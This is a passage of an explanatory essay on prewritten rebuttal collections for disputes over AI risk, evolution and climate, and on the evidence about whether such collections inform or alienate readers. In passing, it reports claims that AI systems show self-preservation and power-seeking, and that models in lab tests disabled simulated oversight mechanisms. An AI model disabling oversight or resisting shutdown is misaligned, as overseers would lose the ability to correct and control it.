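# Do standardized rebuttal resources help or harm public argument about AI risk?

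## What standardized rebuttal resources are and how they might help or harm

A standardized rebuttal resource is a public collection of prewritten answers to objections that keep coming up in a dispute. Each entry contains an objection and its answer, and has its own web address so that people can link to it. Scientists, campaigners and volunteers have built such collections for disputes over evolution, climate change and vaccines, and more recently over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. The collections save their users time, but it is less clear whether they improve the arguments in which people use them.

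In a hypothetical exchange on a discussion site, a software engineer writes that an AI system only pursues the goal its makers gave it, and that nothing about the models she works with suggests they would resist being switched off. Someone who worries about AI replies with only a link to a real page, *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, where the campaign group PauseAI briefly answers six objections. Hers appears under the heading "AI cannot have goals or autonomy". PauseAI answers that complex systems may develop goals of their own, especially self-preservation, that a system without autonomy could still do harm in the wrong hands, and that AI has already shown power-seeking behaviour that nobody trained into it. Some of this bears on her point, but PauseAI wrote it before she posted, so it could not take into account the experience she gave as her reason.

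The person who replied has posted a canned link, which is a link to an entry in place of a reply written for the person. The one who posted it is the sender, the engineer is the recipient, and everyone else who reads the thread is an onlooker. There may be many onlookers. The same link can affect these people differently. The engineer may close the page in irritation, while an onlooker who had wondered about the same thing reads it and learns something. The sender saves ten minutes but perhaps loses a chance to find out, by writing out an answer, whether they have one.

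People who send rebuttals to others may be a large part of the readership. Cook, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*, studied visitors to Skeptical Science, the climate rebuttal site that Cook founded. They suspect that many came to collect material for arguments elsewhere, though they gathered no data on motives.

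### From Usenet questions to rebuttal lists

The format comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. Usenet kept no lasting record of discussions, as Lopez-Ortiz (1998) explained, so the same topics kept returning, to the annoyance of long-time members. A list of frequently asked questions, or FAQ, reposted every month or so, partly made up for this. Living Internet's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) History* credits the first one to Mark Horton, who answered eighteen common questions, such as what "foobar" means. Eugene Miya of NASA began monthly posts for a space mailing list in 1983. According to Hersch (1998), in *FAQs about FAQs*, the "dumb answers" had worn Miya out as much as the repetition, because people answered the same question inconsistently and often without knowing much about it. So from early on, FAQs were meant both to save regulars from repeating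 themselves and to give newcomers better answers.

Its tone was also irritable from early on. In September 1983 Jerry Schwarz announced a list of "questions not to ask", which he then posted under a politer title. A later edition, Gene Spafford's *Frequently Submitted Items*, patiently explains what a smiley face means and how to delete an awkwardly named file, but also warns readers not to "broadcast your laziness and/or ineptitude to the net". Spafford also explained the abbreviation RTFM, a profane instruction to read the manual.

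Spafford made an exception for questions such as what a newsgroup thought about abortion. He didn't answer them, writing that the subject produced more heat than light, and sent people to a separate group to discuss it. Usenet's administrators did much the same with creationism, steering it into the newsgroup talk.origins, which later produced one of the best-known rebuttal collections. The format had developed around questions like the correct meaning of "foobar", which nobody has a considered reason to dispute, but it has since been used for subjects like evolution, on which many people hold considered positions.

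It matters whom a collection is for. An FAQ serves curious readers who have not taken a side. A rebuttal list for opponents has to reach people who have already thought about the matter and disagree. A handbook for one's own side, such as the *Debunking Handbook 2020*, in which 22 researchers advise on how to write corrections, teaches allies how to argue. PauseAI's page shows what can happen when these purposes mix. Its title could be that of a reply to sceptics, but PauseAI refers to them in the third person throughout and concludes that their arguments "generally exhibit flawed reasoning". The group condensed the page from *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) that sorts doubts about AI risk by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". Allies can make good use of that, but a sceptical engineer who follows the link finds her own thinking classified as a mistake.

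### The claim about AI and the objections to it

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the usual reasoning step by step. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a machine to do. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat. Staying in operation and acquiring resources help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, so a system with a badly specified goal would have reason to resist correction. If AI systems also learn to improve themselves, they may become better than people at planning and persuasion, and people could not then regain control.

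The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions for such an outcome: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases in which people passively cede control. Many of the same writers worry separately about people misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons.

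Four objections come up often. The first is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and has to learn about the world by slow observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote a well-known forecast of AI catastrophe, quotes this argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He replies that each generation of models has been more capable than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at the human level. The second objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI does now. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, goes further and argues that the constant focus on doom has made matters worse. The third is distrust of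 the people who warn about extinction. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the threat a story that the AI industry has imposed. The fourth, which some experts hold, is that people will notice dangerous behaviour through monitoring and stop it in time.

A prewritten entry suits some of these better than others. The information deficit model is the assumption that disputes persist because people lack facts, so supplying the facts should end them. Cook and colleagues note that critics have found it simplistic as an account of the climate dispute. Supplying facts works for "foobar", and it may work for a reader who has never heard why a machine might resist being switched off. Marcus's complaint is partly about priorities, and a reader could accept every fact in an entry and still rank present harms first. Ball's is about trust, which a page from a campaign group is unlikely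 to restore. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier survey with the same short title as Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's, has separate categories for objections about priorities, ethics and bias alongside the technical ones, which suggests that missing information is not the only problem.

Rebuttal resources can still supply relevant facts. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge of industry hype by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction objection as a set of premises and check each one. They find no evidence, for example, that talk of existential risk caused the surge of investment in AI, and think it more likely that ChatGPT set off both the investment and the worry.

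No entry can supply an agreed answer to the main question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 round of the same survey gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) reports that Alexander's own estimates have ranged from one in five to one in three. Both Alexander and a sceptic who puts the risk near zero are therefore within the range of expert opinion. An author who lists doubt about AI extinction as a mistake lacks the overwhelming scientific consensus that writers of climate rebuttals can appeal to.

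### Three things that might happen to readers

The hopeful hypothesis is that these resources help readers understand the arguments. Researchers could test this by questioning people before and after they read an entry, and comparing them with similar people who read something unrelated. Agreement with the entry would be weak evidence, since people can agree with a text they have barely followed. Stronger evidence would be that readers can restate the argument in their own words, apply it to an objection they had not met before, and still do both some weeks later. If the engineer could explain exactly why a machine could resist being switched off, but still thought the argument wrong, the entry would have improved understanding without achieving PauseAI's goal of persuasion.

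Where a dispute does have settled facts, researchers often measure discernment, which is agreement with true statements minus agreement with false ones:

D = (mean agreement with facts) − (mean agreement with myths)

Suppose readers rate statements from 1, strong disagreement, to 6, strong agreement. These figures are invented:

| | Before reading | After reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement with facts | 4.8 | 4.7 | −0.1 |
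| Mean agreement with myths | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Discernment (D) | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 |

If readers' agreement with facts falls by 0.1 and their agreement with myths falls by 0.2, discernment rises by 0.1, because −0.1 − (−0.2) = +0.1. Yet readers trust the facts less than they did before. They may have learned to doubt statements on the subject in general, and happened to doubt the false ones a little more. Discernment would also rise by 0.1 if agreement with facts rose by 0.1 and agreement with myths didn't change, which is presumably what most rebuttal writers want. It would rise by the same amount if agreement with facts rose by 0.3 and agreement with myths by 0.2, but then readers would have become more credulous overall. A report of improved discernment therefore means little unless it gives both changes. Cook and colleagues found the first pattern among their readers, whose agreement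 with climate myths and climate facts both fell, the myths by more.

AI risk poses a further difficulty because D can only be measured with statements known to be true or false. Some statements about AI risk meet that condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records, for instance, that models in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", and a researcher could score that as a fact. "AI will probably cause human extinction" is not known to be true or false, so a study that scored it as a fact or a myth would be measuring persuasion rather than D.

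The second hypothesis is that the sides harden. The most dramatic form of this is the backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people believing the false claim more than they would have without it. Measuring backfire therefore requires a comparison with similar people who read no correction. If average belief in a myth rises from 3.0 to 3.2 in both groups, the correction did not change average belief. Sides can also harden without backfire. For example, worried onlookers might read an entry and raise their estimate of the risk from 30% to 40%, while sceptical onlookers read it and stay at 2%. The gap has grown from 28 points to 38, though nobody has moved away from the entry's conclusion. Evidence of hardening would therefore include a wider gap between the groups, as well as greater confidence on each side or less willingness to talk to the other.

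Recipients may also feel dismissed, and this may depend less on what the entry says than on how it is delivered. Researchers could ask recipients whether they think the sender read their comment, understood it and took it seriously. They could also track whether recipients open the link, answer it or leave the conversation. A good test would compare sending a link to the entry with pasting the same text as a reply, writing a reply that addresses the person's own reasons, and not replying at all. Without those comparisons, researchers could easily blame the link for ill feeling caused by the dispute itself.

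The quarrel between Alexander and Pinker shows how much ill feeling a dispute can involve even when nobody links to a standardized rebuttal. In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He apologised for any offence, but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous and said that an attack on an idea is not an attack on a person. Alexander then wrote a closely tailored reply, quoting Pinker's arguments and answering them in order, but he also promised to move on to "directly impugning your honor".

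Pinker said he declined because formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Much public argument is also conducted for spectators, so people who send canned links can argue that they are writing for the onlookers and that reaching them is worth annoying the recipient. That may be right when the onlookers are undecided and the entry is good. But some onlookers will share the engineer's doubts, and they will have seen how the sender treated her.

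## The Index to Creationist Claims and the evolution debate

Usenet's administrators sent arguments about creation to the newsgroup talk.origins, which opened in September 1986 with a message from Horton, who also compiled the first FAQ. By the early 1990s, members were regularly reposting FAQs on the most common subjects. Brett Vickers collected these FAQs on one server in 1994, and in 1995, as a computer science graduate student, he put them on the web as the TalkOrigins Archive.

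Jim Meritt's *The General Anti-Creationism FAQ* was for a time the TalkOrigins Archive's general list of answers. The Archive now keeps it only as a historical document, with a notice that Mark Isaak's *Index to Creationist Claims* is "superior in almost every respect". Isaak's earliest entries date from around 2000. Much of the material came out in 2005 as a book, *The Counter-Creationism Handbook*, which answers more than 400 claims. The online version has since grown to 548 entries, according to the section totals in the Archive's *Generated Claims Index*.

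The University of California Press, which issued a later edition, describes the book's readers as students, teachers, parents and administrators who support teaching evolution but lack the background to answer its critics. The book is therefore a handbook for supporters of evolution, although people also send its entries to opponents.

### Filing claims as folklore

Each claim in the Index has a code. Codes beginning with CA cover philosophy and theology, those beginning with CB cover biology, and the letters continue through fossils, geology, astronomy and physics to CJ, which covers Vedic, Native American and Islamic creationism. CF001 is the claim that the second law of thermodynamics rules out evolution, and the decimals in CF001.1 to CF001.5 mark variants of it. The TalkOrigins Archive explains on the Index's home page that, because "most creationism is folklore", the scheme follows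 the *Motif-Index of Folk-Literature*, in which the folklorist Stith Thompson gave recurring elements of traditional tales a letter and a number.

Some entries in the Index to Creationist Claims cover stories that people retell much as they retell folk tales, with changes of detail and no source that anyone can check. CH505.1 to CH505.8 cover eight separate accounts of people said to have found Noah's ark, including a Russian aviator and a Prince Nouri. CE010 covers the story that NASA's computers discovered a day missing from history, as the Book of Joshua would require.

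Other entries concern arguments that people have worked out and defend, such as whether science may rule out supernatural causes in advance. Calling those folklore implies that people pass them on without thinking about them. A creationist who finds his own argument there has some reason to feel dismissed, like the engineer sent to PauseAI's page. CreationWiki, a creationist encyclopedia, describes the Index as a list of rebuttals to "alleged" creationist arguments, according to the TalkOrigins Archive's log of mentions. Isaak guards against the charge that creationists don't make these arguments by citing, under each claim, a creationist publication where it appears, usually with page numbers.

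The codes also let anyone find and link to the answer to a particular claim in seconds. Skeptical Science later built the same kind of database for climate change.

### What a reader can learn from the entry on the eye

*Claim CB301* (Isaak, 2007) opens with the claim in one sentence: "The eye is too complex to have evolved." It cites two books as sources for the claim, by Walt Brown and Francis Hitching, followed by a response of a few short paragraphs, references, and further reading.

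Isaak begins with a fallacy explanation, a statement of the reasoning error that makes a claim misleading. He calls this error an argument from incredulity, in which someone concludes that a thing didn't happen because they can't imagine how it did. He adds that creationists like to quote Darwin calling the evolution of the eye seemingly absurd, but leave out the three and a half pages in which Darwin went on to propose how the eye could have evolved.

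Isaak then gives evidence that the eye could have evolved. Every intermediate stage that Darwin proposed exists in some living animal, so every stage must be viable. The differences between stages are small, and natural selection should often favour each small improvement. Isaak also cites genetic evidence from a sea squirt called *Ciona*, which has no lens but has a gene very similar to those that make lens proteins in vertebrates. This suggests that the lens developed from parts that animals already had. He ends with a calculation by the biologists Nilsson and Pelger that an eye could evolve in 1,829 steps of 1% each, over 364,000 generations.

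The logic is sound. Brown and Hitching claim that the eye could not have evolved, so a single workable path is enough to refute them, and Isaak openly concedes that nobody knows the exact path because eyes fossilise badly. But he leaves the calculation unexplained. Steps of 1% compound, like interest:

1.01^1829 ≈ 80,000,000

So 1,829 barely noticeable changes can add up to an 80-million-fold change, and over 364,000 generations each step has about 200 generations to spread. Isaak gives neither calculation. He also doesn't say what changes by 1% or how strong Nilsson and Pelger assumed selection to be. A reader of his account could quote the figure of 364,000 but would struggle to defend it.

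He also leaves out Brown's and Hitching's reasoning. Many people think half an eye would be useless, so they doubt that the eye evolved. Isaak answers that objection directly, but in a different entry, CB921.1. Someone sent only a link to CB301 may well think he avoided it.

Unlike CB301, the second-law entry gives readers something they can check for themselves. Creationists argue that everything tends toward disorder, so complex organisms could not have arisen on their own. TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF001* replies that total entropy cannot fall in a closed system, but that the earth is not closed, because sunlight comes in and heat goes out. Under the heading "See for Yourself", it invites readers to look for order appearing in nature, in snowflakes, dust devils and whirlpools, which a creationist can do without trusting Isaak. TalkOrigins Archive's *Thermodynamics, Evolution and Creationism*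 lists longer articles for readers who want more.

The TalkOrigins Archive's volunteers evidently foresaw that people would use the entries as ammunition. On the home page, the Archive calls the collection a "guidepost" and hopes that readers "will not just parrot the information here" but will learn enough to explain it to others. A creationist writing for SharperIron, a Christian website, admits to "mentally checking out of the conversation" when opponents parrot arguments they haven't thought through. The same writer thinks many arguments against young-earth creationism are good and deserve careful answers, so a better-prepared opponent might have gotten through. This is only one person's account, and people can also dismiss an argument as "parroting" to avoid answering it.

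### Replies and copies

The creationist Timothy Wallace wrote a long reply to an earlier FAQ of Isaak's, and Isaak turned sentences from that reply into further entries. In *Claim CF001.1*, Isaak (2000) addresses Wallace's point that systems "left to themselves" become disordered, while TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF001.2* addresses his point that the universe as a whole is a closed system. The first entry contains good examples, such as drying mud that cracks into regular patterns. But Isaak also asks there why creationists argue at such length for claims they "can plainly see are false", which accuses them of lying and adds nothing to the physics.

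*Talk.Origins "Index to Creationist Claims" pt1* (2005), a blog post, concedes that the site sometimes has good points but expresses amusement that evolutionists online think its rebuttals are foolproof. Isaak had written that the amino acids in living things "likely resulted from a selection process", and the blogger objected that nobody had observed such a process. Isaak's "likely" was honest, and a careful reader would probably trust him more for it, but it gave an opponent something to attack.

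Greg Neyman, an evangelical Christian who accepts that the earth is old, borrowed the format of the *Index to Creationist Claims*. Old Earth Ministries' *Young Earth Creationist Argument Index* credits TalkOrigins with the idea and sends readers there for most questions about biology. *Two Sets of Responses to the Claims and Criticisms of Young-Earth Creationists*, a guide from the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians interested in science, notes that Neyman's scientific answers are usually shorter versions of Isaak's. In his entry on the second law of thermodynamics, *Systems left to themselves invariably tend toward disorder*, Neyman keeps Isaak's example of mud cracks but drops the remark about claims that creationists can see are false. He adds that if God guides evolution, no system is left to itself. Below the entry, he assures readers that they can accept an old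 earth and still believe the Bible is the inerrant word of God.

That assurance may matter more than any point about entropy to someone who rejects evolution because it seems to threaten their faith. Researchers could easily test this by giving some believers Isaak's version and others Neyman's, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Arguments that creationists told each other to drop

In the early 2000s the young-earth group Answers in Genesis published a list of arguments that it thought creationists should not use. The list included the story that Darwin renounced evolution on his deathbed, the claim that NASA had found a missing day, and the claim that moon dust proves the moon is young. Isaak rebuts all three in the Index, but this overlap does not by itself show that rebuttal improved the creationists' case.

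The moon dust argument shows why that is only partly right. Creationists had argued that dust falls on the moon at a known rate and should have formed a very thick layer over 4.5 billion years, yet the layer is thin. In *Maintaining Creationist Integrity*, Wieland, Ham and Sarfati (2002) explain on behalf of Answers in Genesis that direct measurements put the rate far below the traditional figure, so a thin layer is no evidence of a young moon. They rely on a review by Snelling and Rush that a creationist journal published in 1993, years before Isaak's first entries, so the Index cannot have prompted that review.

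Outside criticism does seem to have mattered, though. Wieland and colleagues worry that weak arguments give educated people an excuse to "write off" creation and that sceptics use them as straw men. *Creationist arguments we should not use* (2009), a blog's copy of one version of the list, warns that a single faulty argument can make creationists look like "shoddy researchers". Organisations that expect informed critics have a reason to check their own claims, and a public index of rebuttals makes informed critics more common.

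Audiences heard fewer false statements about dust from creationists who took the advice, which is a real gain, but those creationists were no closer to accepting evolution. Wieland and colleagues point out that the dust measurements do not prove an old moon either. Kent Hovind, a popular creationist speaker, rejected the advice, replying that the verdict on moon dust was "not in yet" and that he still thought the argument valid.

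The list was also useful to people outside the group. *Good Advice on Bad Arguments* (2006) is by an old-earth Christian who often refers young-earth friends to the list. They would find it harder to dismiss than the Index, since it comes from their own side.

Supporters of evolution have been less willing to list their own side's bad arguments. RationalWiki's *Arguments evolution supporters shouldn't use* quotes a creationist's observation that they have no such list, and answers that they don't need one because peer review weeds out bad arguments. But peer review doesn't cover forum posts. Creationists have drawn up lists of bad arguments for evolution, such as *Twelve of the Most Annoying Arguments Used against Biblical Creation* from GARBC, an association of Baptist churches. Answers in Genesis produced another twelve, and RationalWiki's *12 Arguments Evolutionists Should Avoid* grants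 that many of those are "perhaps best avoided" but insists that well-informed scientists rarely use them.

### Wise's objection to answering claims one by one

The geologist Donald Wise thought item-by-item rebuttal was a mistake. In *Creationist Geologic Time Scale* (1998) he called it defensive, a series of rear-guard skirmishes. If a scientist answers a claim about moon dust and then one about entropy, the audience spends the evening on supposed faults in science and never looks at the creationist alternative. Wise proposed that scientists make creationists defend their entire account of the earth's history.

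He made this possible by assembling a timeline from creationist publications, with 24 items covering about 6,000 years. In the timeline, coral reefs in Texas grow half a mile thick, the Atlantic opens at half a mile an hour, and a volcano 30,000 feet high forms at Hawaii, all in the single year of Noah's flood. Claims that a speaker might defend separately are much harder to defend together. For example, creationist geologists propose that most of the ocean floor formed during the flood. This would put new rock at 1,100 degrees Celsius under two-thirds of the earth's surface, yet the water above it presumably must not boil. Fast-moving continental plates and collapsing clouds of vapour would have released even more heat. Someone who rebuts these claims one at a time may never consider the total heat.

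The Index's own history gives Wise some support. TalkOrigins Archive's *What's New in An Index to Creationist Claims* (2007) records about a hundred additions and revisions in 21 months, after which the log stops. A creationist can invent a claim in a sentence, and Isaak then has to find references for the answer. The upkeep has since suffered. The newest list of entries, compiled by software, wrongly puts the section on the Bible under the heading "Human evolution". A blogger who endorsed Wise's plan in Scientific American's *An Offensive Strategy for Dealing With Creationist Attacks on Science* liked that it would put the hard work on the creationists.

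The problem with leaving a claim unanswered is that people keep believing it. Someone who believes that the second law of thermodynamics rules out evolution may also suspect that a scientist who replies with a question about coral reefs has no answer.

Many opponents of evolution also don't defend a particular timeline. Ralph Barnes and two colleagues sorted the arguments on 72 websites that promoted creationism, intelligent design or evolution. Barnes reports in *The Arguments for Creationism and the Arguments for Evolution* (Skeptic, 2019) that the intelligent-design sites argued mainly that God exists, usually from the complexity of living things, and made few claims about the earth's past. Of the 184 arguments on the evolution sites, 171 concerned descent with modification, a topic that made up less than 40% of the arguments on creationist sites. The evolution sites offered little on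 other topics, such as the Flood.

Wise needed a rebuttal list himself. Much of his article consists of numbered notes on the items in his timeline, with data, references and warnings about how creationists will respond. Some of this is strong, such as his note on Eniwetok atoll, where drillers found 1.26 kilometres of shallow-water limestone. Even if the whole reef had grown at the fastest rate known for any part of a reef surface, about 7 millimetres a year, the limestone would have taken about 180,000 years to form. But Wise also writes that one coral's record growth of 30 millimetres a year could just about have produced it in the 4,500 years since the Flood. That rate would produce only 135 metres, so a zero is presumably missing. A scientist who repeated the figure in a debate without checking it would be in difficulty if a creationist did the multiplication.

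People can use both methods. The Index has 130 entries on claims about creationism itself, and the TalkOrigins Archive also keeps lists of questions that, in its words, "those slippery creationists never seem to want to answer".

### Students are not opponents

Nobody appears to have measured how the Index affects its readers. More than twenty college courses have used material from the Archive, and the magazine Science Creative Quarterly reprinted some of the Index's entries as *10 Samples from the Index to Creationist Claims*, so teachers and editors evidently thought well of the material. But this is little evidence of whether readers understood evolution better or changed their minds.

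The closest evidence comes from education research on refutation texts. According to *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, a good refutation text explicitly says that a misconception is false, presents the correct idea, and gives enough evidence for the correct idea, such as an explanation of causes. Index entry CB301 roughly fits that description. Experimenters usually compare refutation texts with ordinary expository passages that present the correct idea without mentioning the misconception.

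Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 such comparisons with 3,869 participants and found an average advantage of g = 0.41. The measure g is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation:

g = (mean with refutation text − mean with other text) / standard deviation

An effect size of 0.41 means that the average reader of a refutation text scores higher than about 66% of those who read a non-refutation text. This effect is moderate, but useful for something that takes a teacher almost no effort. It also appears across a broader set of 76 studies, where none of the 26 possible influences that researchers examined reliably changed it.

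The depth of the learning is less certain. In a 2025 experiment, *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of a standard refutation text scored 1.40 points higher than others when they had to explain the idea in their own words, but no better on true-or-false questions. *Refutations in science texts* (2015) found something closer to the reverse among secondary-school students, who corrected confidently held errors more on true-or-false questions than on open ones. Applying the idea to a new text is harder still. In *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, people could do it when the new text followed soon after the refutation, but not after a longer gap. Someone who reads an Index entry today and meets a variant of the claim next month faces the longer gap.

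Outside the classroom, researchers disagree even about how to calculate the average effect of correcting scientific misinformation. Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 2 out of 6 if they never heard it, 5 if they heard it, and 3 if they heard it and then a correction. The correction has lowered belief by two points, but belief is still one point higher than if they had never heard the claim. After Butler and colleagues reanalysed a team's meta-analysis, the team responded in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) that it had never treated these two quantities as the same, and that its main question was what makes corrections work better or worse, not how well they work on average.

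The larger problem in applying the classroom results to the Index is that students usually trust the text. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment that shows how much this may matter. Some participants read a myth about the brain followed by an explanation of why it was wrong, and others read only the myth and the words "This statement is false". The bare statement reduced belief just as much, and the effect was similar a month later. People who change their minds because of the bare statement are probably deferring to whoever wrote the text. A creationist has no reason to defer to Isaak, and a sceptic about AI extinction has no reason to defer to a campaign group, particularly when the experts disagree.

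Committed opponents are also scarce in the classes researchers study. *Teaching genetics prior to teaching evolution improves evolution understanding but not acceptance* reports that 78% of 1,712 school students accepted evolution before studying it, 21% were undecided and 1% rejected it. After the lessons, 85% accepted it, 14% were undecided and still 1% rejected it, so nearly all the movement was among the undecided. In *Measure, Then Show*, which describes a lesson with fossil skulls, a teacher observed that many doubtful students "just don't know" about the evidence. A good entry could help such students and onlookers like them.

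Some committed creationists have changed their minds after years of study. Donald Wise, drawing on the historian Ronald Numbers, describes several young evangelicals who studied geology at university, some of them to defend the Flood, and whose belief in it was badly shaken there. Davis Young still believed in the Flood during his master's degree, lost confidence during his doctorate, and later wrote a book accusing flood geologists of teaching bad science. Kurt Wise (no relation) took his doctorate at Harvard under the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould and remained a creationist.

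## Skeptical Science and its test on its own readers

The volunteers who run Skeptical Science, the best-known rebuttal site in the climate debate, have tested their entries on their readers, which nobody seems to have done for the *Index to Creationist Claims*. The results were mixed, and some of the encouraging ones have a more mundane explanation than the one the volunteers prefer.

The cognitive scientist John Cook started Skeptical Science in 2007. It now has more than 250 entries, which answer claims such as "it's the sun" and "models are unreliable" at up to three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced). Volunteers have made over a thousand translations into 25 languages. The entries attract most of the site's traffic, according to Cook and colleagues, and some get more than 20,000 views a month. Each has a fixed number, so people can cite it much as they cite Isaak's codes. Researchers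 have used the list as a catalogue of climate myths, for example to count the ones that appear in newspaper columns. Others are using the text to train AI models that write rebuttals.

### From myth first to "At a glance"

Early entries opened with the myth. The team later moved the fact to the top, in a box headed "What the science says", because psychologists had advised writers of corrections to make the myth less prominent.

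In late 2022 the volunteers began a larger revision. Mason, Winkler and Rice (2023) explain in *Working in the Rebuttals Update Factory* that some of the basic entries took newcomers straight into technical material. The team therefore began adding an introduction called "At a glance", ideally under 500 words, to each basic entry it revised. They ran their drafts through a readability formula on which higher scores mean easier text, and rewrote anything that scored below 52, roughly the level of Time magazine. A typical entry took two to four hours to revise. The team started with the most popular myths and was soon publishing one revised entry a week, so Skeptical Science has handled upkeep rather better than the Index.

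The new introductions are easier to read but not always kinder. Mason and colleagues write that they sometimes answered rhetoric with rhetoric because a claim as vague as "the climate's changed before" deserved it. Skeptical Science's *Do high levels of CO2 in the past contradict the warming effect* responds to a writer who had called his evidence "killer proof". Its first paragraph contains no climate science. It says that such phrases should "ring alarm bells" and that no credible scientist would write this way. The last paragraph notes that the writer left out a mass extinction and adds, "One wonders why." Readers who found his argument persuasive must get through criticism of his character before they reach any reason to think the argument is wrong.

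### How the site questioned its visitors

From November 2021 to July 2025, Skeptical Science used a pop-up box to invite people who had reached an English-language entry through a Google search to take part in research. Those who agreed rated one statement on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", then went on to the entry. If they scrolled to the bottom, the site asked them in a second box to rate the same statement again.

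Software chose at random whether each person saw a fact or a myth. For the entry on climate models, the fact was that scientists' models have successfully predicted global warming over long periods, and the myth was that the models are "too unreliable to predict future climate", according to *EGU2026*, an account by the site's coordinator (BaerbelW, 2026).

The pop-up appeared to 858,016 visitors. Only 13,432 of them, or 1.6%, agreed to take part and answered the first question, and 6,261 answered the second. Of these, 3,146 had rated a fact and 3,115 a myth.

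To compare the two groups, Cook and colleagues converted every answer to an accuracy score from 1 to 6, where 6 meant strong agreement with a fact or strong disagreement with a myth. Before reading anything, 46.3% of participants already had the top score, and 66.5% were on the accurate side of the scale. The next most common score was 1, and relatively few participants were undecided.

After reading, people agreed less with the myths (p = 0.001), but they also agreed less with the facts (p = 0.006). A p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work, so neither drop looks like the result of chance. But when the researchers combined all the accuracy scores, the improvement was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49).

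This last figure matters more than it might seem. Cook and colleagues also write that discernment rose. But the two groups were almost the same size, so:

average change in accuracy ≈ (change in agreement with facts − change in agreement with myths) / 2

That is half the change in discernment, so if the change in accuracy could easily be chance, the change in discernment could be too. The experiment supports the narrower finding that people agreed less with myths after reading, along with the unwelcome finding about facts.

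The size of the changes is also unclear. The researchers describe the overall effect as small, but the measure they report normally equals 0.5 when nothing has changed, and their values are 0.05 for facts and 0.08 for myths, so they presumably calculated it in some other way. Skeptical Science was less cautious in its own announcement, telling supporters that the experiment "confirmed that our rebuttals are effective in reducing belief in climate myths".

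### No control group

The announcement overstates the experiment's result because every participant read an entry. Without a comparison group of similar people who answered the same question twice and read something unrelated in between, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the entries.

People may, for example, be a little less inclined to agree with any statement the second time they see it, perhaps because they are impatient or suspect a trick. That would lower agreement with both facts and myths, which is what happened. If this explained the whole drop, the entries would have had no effect.

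Another possibility is that people choose less extreme answers the second time. Most participants began near the accurate end of the scale, so this would lower agreement with facts and raise agreement with myths. It might therefore explain the decline in agreement with facts, but not why agreement with myths also fell. The fall in agreement with myths is evidence in the site's favour, though only a control group could rule out the first explanation.

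More than half of the participants who answered the first question never answered the second, and the researchers excluded them. Some were probably just busy, but others may have closed the entry because they found it unconvincing or irritating. If those readers left more often than satisfied ones did, the results make the entries look more effective than they are.

Those who did reach the bottom often got there quickly. The median time between the two questions was one minute, including the time spent answering the first. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a 500-word introduction alone takes two minutes. An anonymous referee of the paper by Cook and colleagues pointed out that people could have scrolled down without reading, and suggested excluding the fastest. Another reviewer, Theresia Bilola, thought a minute was arguably too short to take in a complex rebuttal.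 Cook replied that people skim websites in practice, and that a preliminary analysis without the fast readers had given the same statistical results.

The first part of this reply is fair if the question is what the site does for a typical visitor. It doesn't show whether reading an entry improves understanding, since many participants can't have read one. The second part is slightly awkward for the site, because if the text were changing people's minds, those who read it properly should have changed more than those who scrolled quickly to the bottom. Cook also mentioned in his replies that the team had found no significant relationship between how easy an entry was to read and how much it improved accuracy, which was discouraging for volunteers who had spent months on readability scores.

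The experiment is also limited because all its participants came from Google, where they had searched for something and chosen this result. It excluded anyone who had followed a canned link from an argument elsewhere. A person whose opponent has just sent them to the entry on climate models may read it in a very different mood from someone who typed "are climate models reliable?" into a search engine.

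### Regression to the mean

Accuracy improved most among participants who started with the least accurate answers. Cook and colleagues call this encouraging and conclude that the site is "effective in changing the minds of those most dismissive about climate change". If that were right, it would be one of the most hopeful findings about rebuttal resources, because committed opponents are the hardest to reach.

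But the same pattern would appear if the entries had no effect, because people's answers to survey questions vary by chance. Someone who half believes a myth may choose "agree" one minute and "slightly agree" the next, misread the statement, or click the wrong option. The people with the lowest scores will therefore include some who scored lower than they usually would. When those people answer again, their scores tend to be closer to their usual ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

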